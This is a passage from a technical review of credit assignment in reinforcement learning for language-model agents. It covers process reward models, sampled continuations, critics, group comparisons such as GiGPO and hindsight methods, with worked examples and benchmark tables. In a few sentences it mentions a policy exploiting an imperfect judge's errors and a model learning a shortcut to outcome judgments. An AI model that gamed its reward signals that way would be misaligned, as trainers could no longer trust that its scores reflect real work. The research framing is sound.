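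After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. Under this rule, the calculation in attempt C gets −1 even though its arithmetic is correct. Two people labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see suggestions from three language models, which may have increased their agreement. When other annotators labelled 100 of the attempts without suggestions, they agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

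These labels also show that the final result is a poor measure of individual steps. In failed attempts at the function-calling tasks, 64.3% of steps were correct and useful. In successful attempts at HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, 14.0% of steps were wrong.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are too expensive to collect for every new task and model. Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces them with sampling. A program takes an attempt up to the end of a step, lets a model finish it several times and checks the final answers. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give a common rule for turning the results into a label:

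$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any continuation succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model now sometimes recovers from a wrong rate by noticing that its direction is wrong and requesting the rate again. A program samples eight continuations after each kind of rate call. Six succeed after the right rate and one after the wrong rate. Both calls get a label of 1 because each has at least one successful continuation, so a PRM trained on these labels learns to ignore the rate's direction.

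More sampling makes this worse. If the true chance of recovery is 1/8, at least one continuation succeeds 66% of the time with eight samples and 99% of the time with 32. The rule works best when a model almost never recovers from a mistake, which is less often the case if it can check its own work.

Using the fraction of successes as the label preserves the difference between the two calls, giving 0.75 for the right call and 0.125 for the wrong one, with standard errors of about 0.15 and 0.12. If the model still fetches the right rate three times in four, the value before the call is 3/4 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 0.125, or about 0.59. The right call then has a progress of +0.16 and the wrong one −0.47.

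Neither version measures correctness, because a model can reach the right answer despite a mistake. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, people found a faulty step in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on the easiest problem set and 51.8% on the hardest.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute for agents. Labelling a 64-turn coding attempt with eight continuations per turn would take about 16,000 further turns if every continued attempt also ended at turn 64. Each continuation would also have to start with the files and server state as they were at that point in the original attempt.

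### Learned value estimates

To avoid repeating tool calls, Xi and colleagues label each step using the PRM's own predictions from later in the same attempt. Let $M_t$ be its current estimate of the chance of success after step $t$. Generalized advantage estimation turns these estimates into an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, using the differences $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}$ in place of the critic's errors. The step's label is then $\hat{Q}_t = \hat{A}_t + M_{t-1}$, except that the last step's label is the actual outcome. For example, suppose the PRM gives attempt B a 0.6 chance of success after the rate call and 0.5 after the calculation without tax, and the attempt then fails. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and the outcome in place of the last estimate, the labels are 0.425 for the rate call and 0.25 for the calculation. Both are below the PRM's estimates, and the failure lowers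 the later one more. Successful attempts with the same rate call raise its label again, so the PRM's estimates can still improve.

Xi and colleagues train the PRM to match both these labels and the changes between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}(M_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2 + \beta\big((M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]$$

They tested the PRM mainly by using it to guide a search. The search kept eight partial attempts at a time and tried eight possible next steps from each. These are the results, in percent, for a 3-billion-parameter agent on simulated shopping (WebShop), instructions in a grid world (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft):

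| What the scoring model predicts | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Chance of success after each step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Chance of success and progress (AgentPRM) | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gain is large on two tasks and negligible on BabyAI. These results are only indirect evidence about training, because a wrong score in training changes the model instead of affecting just one choice in a search.

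The method also assumes that tools behave predictably, so that the value before a step equals the value after the previous one. If the exchange-rate service times out after a correct call, the attempt becomes less likely to succeed, and the formula attributes that drop to the model's next step.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) presents another method called AgentPRM. Its labels depend on whether a call can eventually lead to success. Small models trained with it beat GPT-4o on ALFWorld's household tasks.

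### Progress as another model would make it

As of October 2024, PRMs with automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the rewards measured the wrong quantity. They reward each step for its progress, but measure that progress with a separate model, which they call the prover. For a policy $\pi$ and a prover $\mu$, the effective reward for a step is

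$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The prover has to differ from the policy. If they were the same, the expression would equal $(1+\alpha)A^{\pi}(s,a) + V^{\pi}(s)$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the average update, and the other term gives the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by $1+\alpha$.

A very strong prover is no use either, because it can succeed from almost any state. If one completion succeeds with probability $Q$, a prover that makes $K$ completions and needs only one to be right succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. In the rate example, $Q$ is 0.75 after the right call and 0.125 after the wrong one. A prover with 32 completions then succeeds almost 100% of the time after the right call and 99% after the wrong one, so it barely distinguishes them. On a harder task, however, where single completions succeed 10% of the time after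 one step and 2% after another, using four completions widens the gap from 8 to 27 percentage points.

Setlur and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised update. The guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's actions, and shrinks if the prover and the policy rank those actions too differently. A prover weaker than the policy can therefore still be useful.

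They confirmed this in training on the MATH benchmark. Models with 2 and 9 billion parameters finished more than 7 points above the same models trained on outcome rewards, and the 2-billion-parameter model needed only about a sixth of the samples to reach the same accuracy. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, which both policies soon surpassed. For labelling, they found it better to use a small number of samples on many different attempts, and a larger number on more continuations per step.

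Progress looks like potential-based shaping, since each reward is a change in the prover's chance of success. If a trainer summed these changes to the end of the attempt, they would cancel and leave the final reward minus the prover's chance at the current state. The update would again be the ordinary one, only larger. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress. This lets the prover influence learning, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

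### Rewards from log-probability ratios

A PRM can also learn from final results alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses a language model $\pi_\phi$ as the PRM and compares its probabilities with those of a reference model. The reward for a token $y_t$ is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that correct solutions get a high total reward and incorrect ones get a low total reward. Tokens more typical of correct solutions then get positive rewards. In experiments with 33,000 mathematical instructions and eight solutions for each, adding step labels brought no further improvement.

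PRIME, a 2025 method, keeps training such a process reward model during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the model from the outcomes of new attempts and adds the model's token rewards to the outcome reward. Because PRIME scores individual tokens, its rewards can be very noisy over a long attempt.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, moved the reward to the step. In their method, iStar, the reward for a complete step $a_t$ is

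$$r_\phi(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous version of the policy. They train $\pi_\phi$ on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better ($\tau^+$) and one worse ($\tau^-$), by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r_\phi(s_t^+, a_t^+) - \sum_{t} r_\phi(s_t^-, a_t^-)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the fare task, the old policy makes the right rate call with probability 0.75 and the wrong one with probability 0.25. Suppose the trained PRM gives them 0.90 and 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards are log(0.90/0.75) = +0.18 and log(0.10/0.25) = −0.92. No person or program had to label either call.

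Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on WebShop with three random seeds. It completed 77.4% of tasks with final rewards alone, 81.5% with PRIME and 86.5% with iStar. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, iStar raised the success rate from 86.3% to 91.7%.

The loss compares only whole attempts, so nothing directly checks each step's score. iStar's results show that these step scores can help training, but not that they identify the step that went wrong.

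### Critics that know more than the agent

During training, the designer often has information that the agent won't have once deployed, such as a reference solution. *SWEET-RL* (2025) gives this information to the critic. The agent acts according to $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history, while the critic estimates an advantage $A(h_t, a_t, c)$ that also depends on the hidden information $c$. A critic given the correct fare of 418.88 dollars can identify a rate of 0.91 as a mistake without first learning from many failures.

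The method raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other leading algorithms on ColBench, a set of collaborative programming and web-design tasks. A critic of this kind can give a reasonable action too low a score, for example when an agent has to guess between two designs and the user wants the one it didn't choose. These errors average out over many users, as long as the hidden information varies as it will in practice.

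### The Tool-call Reward Model

Ma, Yang and colleagues score calls for usefulness as well as correctness. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-Call Reward Model* (2026), each call $i$ gets a label

$$s_i = s_i^{\text{necessity}} \cdot s_i^{\text{quality}}$$

Necessity is 1 if the call makes progress on the task, and quality is 1 if the model used the tool properly. The correct rate call in attempt B gets 1, even though the attempt fails. Fetching the same rate again gets 0 for necessity, and the wrong-direction call in attempt C gets 0 for quality.

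DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, made the labels after reading each complete attempt. The reward model then learned to predict them from the text up to the tool's reply, so it imitates a judgment made with hindsight. A 3-billion-parameter model needed only 10,000 labelled attempts. In training, its scores had a small weight beside the final reward, 0.05 with PPO and 0.01 with GRPO. These are average accuracies, in percent, with the final reward alone and with the call scores added:

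| Task and policy | PPO | PPO with call scores | GRPO | GRPO with call scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3 billion parameters | 32.8 | 34.9 | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| Search, 7 billion | 37.9 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| Mathematics with code, 1.5 billion | 41.5 | 43.5 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Mathematics with code, 7 billion | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 53.7 |

The gains are small, between 1.2 and 2.2 points, but appear in all eight comparisons. Some depend on very few problems. With GRPO and the smallest model, about two-thirds of the gain in mathematics came from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems.

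Ma and colleagues also tested the two halves of the label, quality and necessity, separately. With quality alone, accuracy was lowest because the agent made too many calls. With necessity alone, the agent made fewer calls, but some of them were worse.

### SWiRL

Goldie and colleagues dispense with a trained PRM altogether. Their method, Step-Wise Reinforcement Learning or SWiRL, uses a general language model to judge every step, and collects all of its tool results before training begins. It works as follows:

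1. A 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, attempts a set of questions with a search engine or a calculator. The main data set has 50,000 attempts at 10,000 questions from HotPotQA, each limited to five steps. A second has 37,500 attempts at 7,500 word problems from GSM8K, each limited to ten.
2. A program splits an attempt with $k$ steps into $k$ training examples. Each contains everything up to one step, including earlier tool results.
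3. A filter removes some of the attempts. In the process filter, the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads every step and decides whether it was reasonable given what came before. An attempt stays only if all of its steps pass.
4. In training, the model writes a new step for each stored example, the judge scores that step, and the policy gradient raises the expected score.

The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{T},\, a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(a \mid s)\big]$$

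where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of stored states and $R$ is the judge's score. For attempt A, these would be the states in the three training records shown earlier. The judge scores each new step without running it, which makes training fast and easy to repeat, since no search engine or calculator has to respond. But the model never meets the consequences of its new steps, and the stored states come from its behaviour before training.

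Goldie and colleagues compared four ways of filtering the HotPotQA data: no filter, the process filter, a filter that kept only attempts with correct final answers, and both filters together. The process filter alone worked best on every test. Keeping only correct answers gave worse results than no filter on every test except MuSiQue, a question-answering test. They suggest that the method benefits from training on both successful and failed attempts. The reward also doesn't depend on the recorded answer, so a failed attempt can still supply useful states. Removing failures also removes many of the hardest questions.

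By contrast, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy the stored steps, worked best with both filters. Even then, the model was worse than it was before fine-tuning.

These are SWiRL's accuracies, in percent, with tools available in every case:

| Training | GSM8K | HotPotQA | CofCA | BeerQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 54 | 59 | 45 |
| SWiRL on GSM8K | 79 | 71 | 56 | 68 | 49 |
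| SWiRL on HotPotQA | 76 | 73 | 62 | 68 | 50 |

Training only on HotPotQA with a search engine raised accuracy on GSM8K with a calculator from 65% to 76%. This relative gain of 16.9%, the method's best-known result, was measured on 300 problems. On a larger sample of 1,500, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 76.5%, a relative gain of 11.7%, with 95% intervals of about 2 points either way. Training therefore does transfer between the two kinds of task, though the gain is probably smaller than 16.9%. The paper's other figure for GSM8K, 21.5%, comes from training on GSM8K itself.

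A thousand attempts were enough for solid gains, while 100 were not. Models with 2 and 9 billion parameters improved on HotPotQA, but their gains did not carry over reliably to other tests.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also graded the GSM8K answers, so the same model supplied the reward and the test score. The risk here is small because the grader was given the correct answer. A manual check of 100 verdicts found that it had accepted four wrong answers, all because of units. More importantly, Goldie and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on final answers with the same data, so the experiments show that a judge's step scores can train a model, but not that they work better than a final reward.

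### Finding the first bad step

A judging model must be able to locate errors in an attempt to be useful for penalising the steps responsible. *ProcessBench* tests this ability on 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty and faultless solutions. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the PRMs in the first experiments generalised badly to hard problems, and general models given grading instructions often outperformed them.

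Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, give newer results:

| Model | Source of its training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, log-probability ratios | Final results of 197,000 attempts | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None; instructions only | 60.3 |
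| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None; instructions only | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | Final results of 3,200 attempts | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None; instructions only | 87.9 |

The two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B differ by almost 28 points, partly because *ProcessBench* tests whether a model can find the first incorrect step, while Math-Shepherd's labels measure whether the model can still succeed. A PRM can be adequate at predicting success even if it is poor at locating errors. The low score for log-probability ratios fits this pattern, since iStar's rewards improved training without evidence that they located errors.

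Agents' mistakes are harder to find. *AgentProcessBench* tested 20 models, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of attempts. The best open model did so in 52.0%. The two measures differ because a model can miss the first error but still correctly mark the later steps, which inherit that error, as wrong.

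Neutral steps were the hardest to classify, since their usefulness often depends on what the agent does with the result. Models also tended to approve too many steps. Rewards from such a judge would often reinforce steps that achieved nothing. Longer training against any imperfect judge also lets the policy find more of the judge's errors.

### Training on final judgments alone

The last method in the table, TIPS, dates from September 2026. A model reads an attempt, reasons about it, labels every step and then judges whether the attempt succeeded. The reward is 1 if this judgment is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the model's whole response, so reasoning that leads to correct judgments becomes more likely.

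On *ProcessBench*, this raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2, using 3,200 attempts with known results. The reasoning is essential, since training improved a related model's F1 by 13.9 points when it could reason before labeling, but by only 0.7 points when it could not.

The paper explains the effect with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the model's reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $R$ what the model has already computed before it reasons, and $P_e$ its error rate on outcomes. Then

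$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning carries about the step labels. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is large if the model can't guess the outcome at a glance, and $H_b(P_e)$, the entropy of its errors, is small if it usually judges the outcome correctly. $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even with the true step labels. It is small in mathematics because a solution with no faulty step almost always has the right answer.

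An agent can fail without taking a clearly wrong step, for example by stopping before it has enough evidence. The outcome is then less informative about the steps, and the gains were smaller. On *AgentProcessBench*, the share of attempts in which the model found the first error rose by 2.5, 4.5 and 5.4 points for the three models tested. The best model reached 49.1%. One model's score rose 17.2 points on web research but fell 3.2 points on HotPotQA.

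A model can also learn to judge outcomes by a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging outcomes while its step labels first improved and then got worse. The paper recommends stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses begin to get shorter, a rule that requires no step labels.

Human labels may still be the better choice for agents. Fan and colleagues trained a model on the step labels of 800 attempts, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The data contain five attempts at each task, so if some tasks appeared in both the training and test sets, part of that gain may come from familiarity with those tasks.

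Zhang treats scores from critics, judges, PRMs and probability ratios as proxies for credit until someone has calibrated them. A designer can calibrate a score on a small set of tasks whose files and servers are easy to restore. If the score is meant to measure progress, the designer samples continuations before and after each of about a hundred steps and compares the change in success rate with the score. If it is meant to measure correctness, people have to label the same steps, because when a model recovers well from its mistakes, its success rate will barely fall after a bad step.

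## Dividing a final reward among the steps

Suppose a program scores only the finished attempt. Each step's credit still has an exact value, which is the change in value that the step brings about. The states of the fare task have the values given earlier: 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after the right rate and 0 after the wrong one. A correct calculation then raises the value to 1, and a calculation without tax lowers it to 0. The credits are therefore:

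| Attempt | Rate call | Calculation | Final answer | Sum | Reward minus 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1/6 | +1/3 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| B | +1/6 | −2/3 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| C | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| D | +1/6 | +1/3 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/2 |

The credits in each row add up to the reward minus the starting value, because the values in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. If a tool's replies are unpredictable, some of these changes are due to luck, and a step's true advantage is the average change over all the replies the tool might have given.

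Credits can add up to the correct total and still be divided wrongly among the steps. If an estimator put the state after the right rate at 0.4 instead of 2/3, attempt B's credits would be −0.1, −0.4 and 0. They would still add up to −1/2, but the correct call would get negative credit. An error in one intermediate value always moves credit between the steps on either side of it without changing the sum.

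### Sampling continuations

Sampled continuations can estimate these values, just as they can label steps for a process reward model. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, built a training method on this idea. For each state in an attempt, the model writes $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, and the credit is the difference between neighbouring averages:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat{A}(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

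The rest of the algorithm is PPO. All tokens in a reasoning step receive the same credit, and the model does not train on the continuations, which are used only to estimate values. The policy gradient is correct on average even with $K = 1$. A larger $K$ reduces the noise, and raising it from 1 to 3 to 9 improved a 1.1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH.

With nine continuations per state, VinePPO beat PPO and GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time with the larger model and a third of the time with the smaller. The two methods differ only in how they estimate advantages, so comparing them isolates the effect of credit assignment. The comparison with GRPO isolates it less well because it matched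 the number of training attempts without counting VinePPO's extra continuations.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also examined why PPO's critic did worse. They sampled five possible next steps from the same state, measured the value of each with 256 continuations, and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest score. For most of training, it did so about as often as random guessing would. Yet the critics explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, which normally indicates a good critic. A critic can probably reach such figures by scoring easy problems higher than hard ones, even if it can't pick out the steps that help.

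VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value 70% to 90% of the time. An estimate from nine samples can't come that close to a value of 0.5, because the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56. The high accuracy therefore implies that most states were almost certain to lead to success or to failure. This fits the paper's finding that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success.

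For agents, the main obstacle is again the need to restore the environment and pay for every further tool call.

### Branching trees

A training system can save work by also training on the continuations. Several attempts share a beginning and branch later, forming a tree. Suppose the system samples four rate calls, three right and one wrong, and completes the task three times from each. If the results match the model's probabilities, two of the three completions succeed after each right call and none succeed after the wrong one. The average reward is then 2/3 after a right call, 0 after the wrong one, and 1/2 over the whole tree. Subtracting the tree's average from each branch's average gives a credit of +1/6 for each right call and −1/2 for the wrong one.

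This tree contains 28 steps (4 + 12 + 12), while 12 separate attempts would contain 36. However, branching late measures early decisions less well than late ones. The 12 results here depend on only four rate calls, so the estimate of the starting value has a standard error of 0.19, compared with 0.14 for 12 separate attempts. This makes it about as reliable as an estimate from seven separate attempts.

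A search that spends more samples on promising branches can also bias the averages. If it runs the task to the end three times after each right call but only once after the wrong one, six of the ten runs succeed, and a plain average gives a starting value of 0.6. Averaging within each branch first, then across the branches, restores the value of 0.5.

Zhang describes two methods of this kind. TEMPO branches a solution where the model could have continued differently. It then passes the results back up the tree, combining them with estimates at the inner branches. AT²PO calculates advantages for an agent's turns with a tree search. For agents, each branch needs its own copy of the environment, or one branch's file changes will affect the others.

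### Attempts that reach the same state

Ordinary attempts at the same task often pass through the same state without any planning. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences to compare individual steps. Their method, GiGPO, collects all steps that start from the same environment state, such as the same web page, and compares the discounted returns that followed them. For a step from state $s$ with return $G_t^{(i)}$, the credit is

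$$A^S = G_t^{(i)} - \mathrm{mean}\big\{G_{t'}^{(j)} : s_{t'}^{(j)} = s\big\}$$

In one version, GiGPO also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. It then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

In the fare task, attempts A, B and D all reach the same state after the correct rate call. Their returns from there are 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. GiGPO therefore gives the calculation in B an advantage of 0 − 2/3 = −2/3 and those in A and D +1/3 each, which are the true advantages. At the opening state, the returns are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so B's correct rate call gets −1/2, as it does under GRPO. GiGPO compares each step with a better average than GRPO does, but it still credits the step with everything that followed it.

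Discounting can favor one step over another even when both lead to the same final reward. Feng and colleagues give an example from WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another, it clicks through to the next page and fails. With a discount of 0.95 and a purchase one step after opening the right item, the returns are 0.86 for opening the wrong item, 0.95 for opening the right one and 0 for going to the next page. This order is sensible, but opening the wrong item still gets a credit of about +0.25 because the agent went on to succeed.

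With a 7-billion-parameter model and eight attempts per task, GiGPO completed 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, the two methods scored 72.8% and 66.1%. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing either the step comparison or the comparison of whole attempts lowered the scores considerably. The grouping needed about half a second in an iteration of six minutes, or 0.15% of the time. (The paper's own figure of less than 0.002% does not match these timings.)

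GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of them did, partly because an untrained agent goes in loops. Late in training, most groups of matching states had six to eight members because the eight attempts had become nearly identical, which leaves fewer different actions to compare. If no state recurs, the step term is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) argues that grouping decisions by state may mean comparing decisions made at different points in the task. For example, an agent that has to put two objects on a shelf may enter the same room before and after placing the first. The room looks the same both times, but the agent is much closer to success on the second visit.

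*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GiGPO finds the step that ruined an attempt. A language model marked the decisive error in failed ALFWorld attempts, and the researchers ranked each attempt's steps by the penalty GiGPO gave them. An attempt scored 1 if the marked step had the largest penalty, 1/2 if it had the second largest, and so on. The average score, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.303 for GiGPO and 0.266 for a random order. The marks are a model's opinion and not measured effects, but the result suggests that GiGPO can greatly improve training while locating errors only slightly better than chance.

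### Critics at step boundaries

A critic generalises from the states it was trained on, so it doesn't need extra continuations or repeated states. However, VinePPO's results showed that a token-level critic can rank steps badly. Two methods for agents estimate values only where the model makes a decision.

*ArCHer* (2024) trains two models on complete responses, one for the action value $Q(s,a)$ and one for the state value $V(s)$. The $Q$ model learns from temporal differences, so its target for a response is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The $V$ model learns the average of $Q$ over responses sampled from the policy. The policy then trains token by token, with the response's estimated advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, as its reward. For the correct rate call, this reward would be 2/3 − 1/2 = +1/6.

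The two value models can learn from stored attempts by earlier versions of the policy, which matters when tool calls are expensive. However, the method has to keep extra models in memory, and its targets carry an error in one state's value back into the values of the states that lead to it.

*Turn-PPO* uses a single critic and reads its estimate at the last token before the model responds, when the latest tool output is already in the context. The difference between two such estimates gives the error for one turn, and generalized advantage estimation combines these errors. This takes no more computation than token-level PPO and allows $\lambda$ to be set below 1. The best setting was $\lambda = 0.9$ with a discount of 0.99 per turn. At the token level, both had to stay at 1 because even a slight reduction would keep the final reward from reaching the early tokens.

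The choice of $\lambda$ determines how much of the later outcome a step receives. These are the credits for attempt B if every method knew the exact values, with $\gamma = 1$ and no division by the standard deviation:

| Method | Rate call | Calculation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value (VinePPO, or a critic with $\lambda = 0$) | +0.17 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Critic with $\lambda = 0.9$ | −0.43 | −0.67 | 0 |
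| GiGPO's step term, or a critic with $\lambda = 1$ | −0.50 | −0.67 | 0 |
| GRPO | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

At $\lambda = 0.9$, the correct call therefore receives a penalty even with a perfect critic. In attempts A and D the same call gets +0.47, and the average over all three attempts is again +1/6. A lower $\lambda$ would remove the noise but make training depend more on the critic's estimates, which are never perfect in practice.

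These are the average rewards from the paper's experiments on WebShop and Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle:

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, by token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

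Turn-PPO's gains over token-level PPO are small on WebShop and large on Sokoban. Turn-PPO also limits the size of each update by turn instead of by token, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole difference. The method was sensitive to its settings, and the critic needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's.

Whether a critic beats group comparison seems to depend on the setup. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments with the larger model, PPO with a critic scored slightly above GRPO (80.4% against 77.6%). With the smaller model, it scored far below GRPO (54.4% against 72.8%).

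### Judging a step with hindsight

Once an attempt has succeeded, one can ask how typical each of its steps is of success. Hindsight credit assignment, a method from 2019, compares the probability of an action among successful attempts with its ordinary probability. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the values:

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

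Both successful attempts at the fare task fetched the right rate, and the model fetches it three times in four, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Multiplying by the starting value of 1/2 gives an action value of 2/3, and subtracting the starting value gives a credit of +1/6, as before. For the wrong call, the ratio is 0 and the credit is −1/2.

The difficulty lies in estimating the probability in the numerator. The original method trained a separate model for it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent itself. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and computes how probable the agent's own action is in light of it. The hindsight score is

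$$\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, s_t, \text{outcome})\Big)$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the action's tokens and $\kappa$ is a temperature. HCAPO divides this score by the average score of all steps in the same attempt, limits the result to a fixed range, and multiplies it by the return. After normalisation, the product joins the GRPO advantage. Scoring existing text is much faster than writing new text, so this takes only 8.3% of the training time.

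HCAPO departs from the formula by dividing each step's hindsight score by the attempt's average instead of by the policy's own probability for the action, which training already computes. The ratio therefore compares a step with the other steps in the attempt, when it should compare the action with its alternatives. Suppose the three steps of attempt A have hindsight scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The third step, copying 418.88 into the final answer, gets the highest ratio, 1.11, although it deserves no credit because the model would have copied the number anyway.

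Another problem is that failed attempts have a return of 0, so the product for each of their steps is also 0, whatever the hindsight scores are. The ratio therefore does not help distinguish B's correct call from its faulty calculation.

HCAPO clearly beat GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, completing 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks. Its advantage over GiGPO is doubtful. Tan and colleagues took GiGPO's scores of 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop from the original GiGPO paper, but another version of GiGPO in that paper reached 75.2% on WebShop. HCAPO also shortened WebShop attempts to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. The share of steps with low hindsight scores fell too, but the shorter attempts are better evidence that HCAPO removes useless steps, because training directly rewards high hindsight scores.

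*GraphHCA* (2026) also identifies the hindsight probability as the practical weakness and proposes replacing HCAPO's extra pass with a closed-form calculation. Zhu and colleagues use verbal hindsight, in which the agent names its errors after each attempt and quotes the steps where they occurred. A program checks the quotes, and a statistical model estimates from final results how harmful each type of error is. Each attempt's penalty then goes to the steps with confirmed errors.

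This raised the score for locating the decisive error to 0.494, and the method works even when every attempt in a group fails. Starting from the same 4-billion-parameter checkpoint, it beat GiGPO by 10.4 points on ALFWorld but trailed it by 2.7 points on search questions. It also needed a stronger model to write the first diagnoses, so it uses more information than the final rewards.

### The process rewards hidden in GRPO

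GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, yet the earlier example showed that its updates can still divide credit correctly. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove a general version of this result. Let $g$ be the set of attempts with identical text up to and including a certain token. At that token, all of them change the same probability in the same context, so their updates add up:

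$$\sum_{i \in g} (R_i - \bar{R}) = |g|\,(\bar{R}_g - \bar{R})$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the whole group and $\bar{R}_g$ is the mean over $g$. For the shared rate call, the total of +0.5 found earlier equals +1/6 from each of attempts A, B and D. GRPO therefore makes the same update as a process reward model that scores each shared beginning by the average result of the attempts that continue from it.

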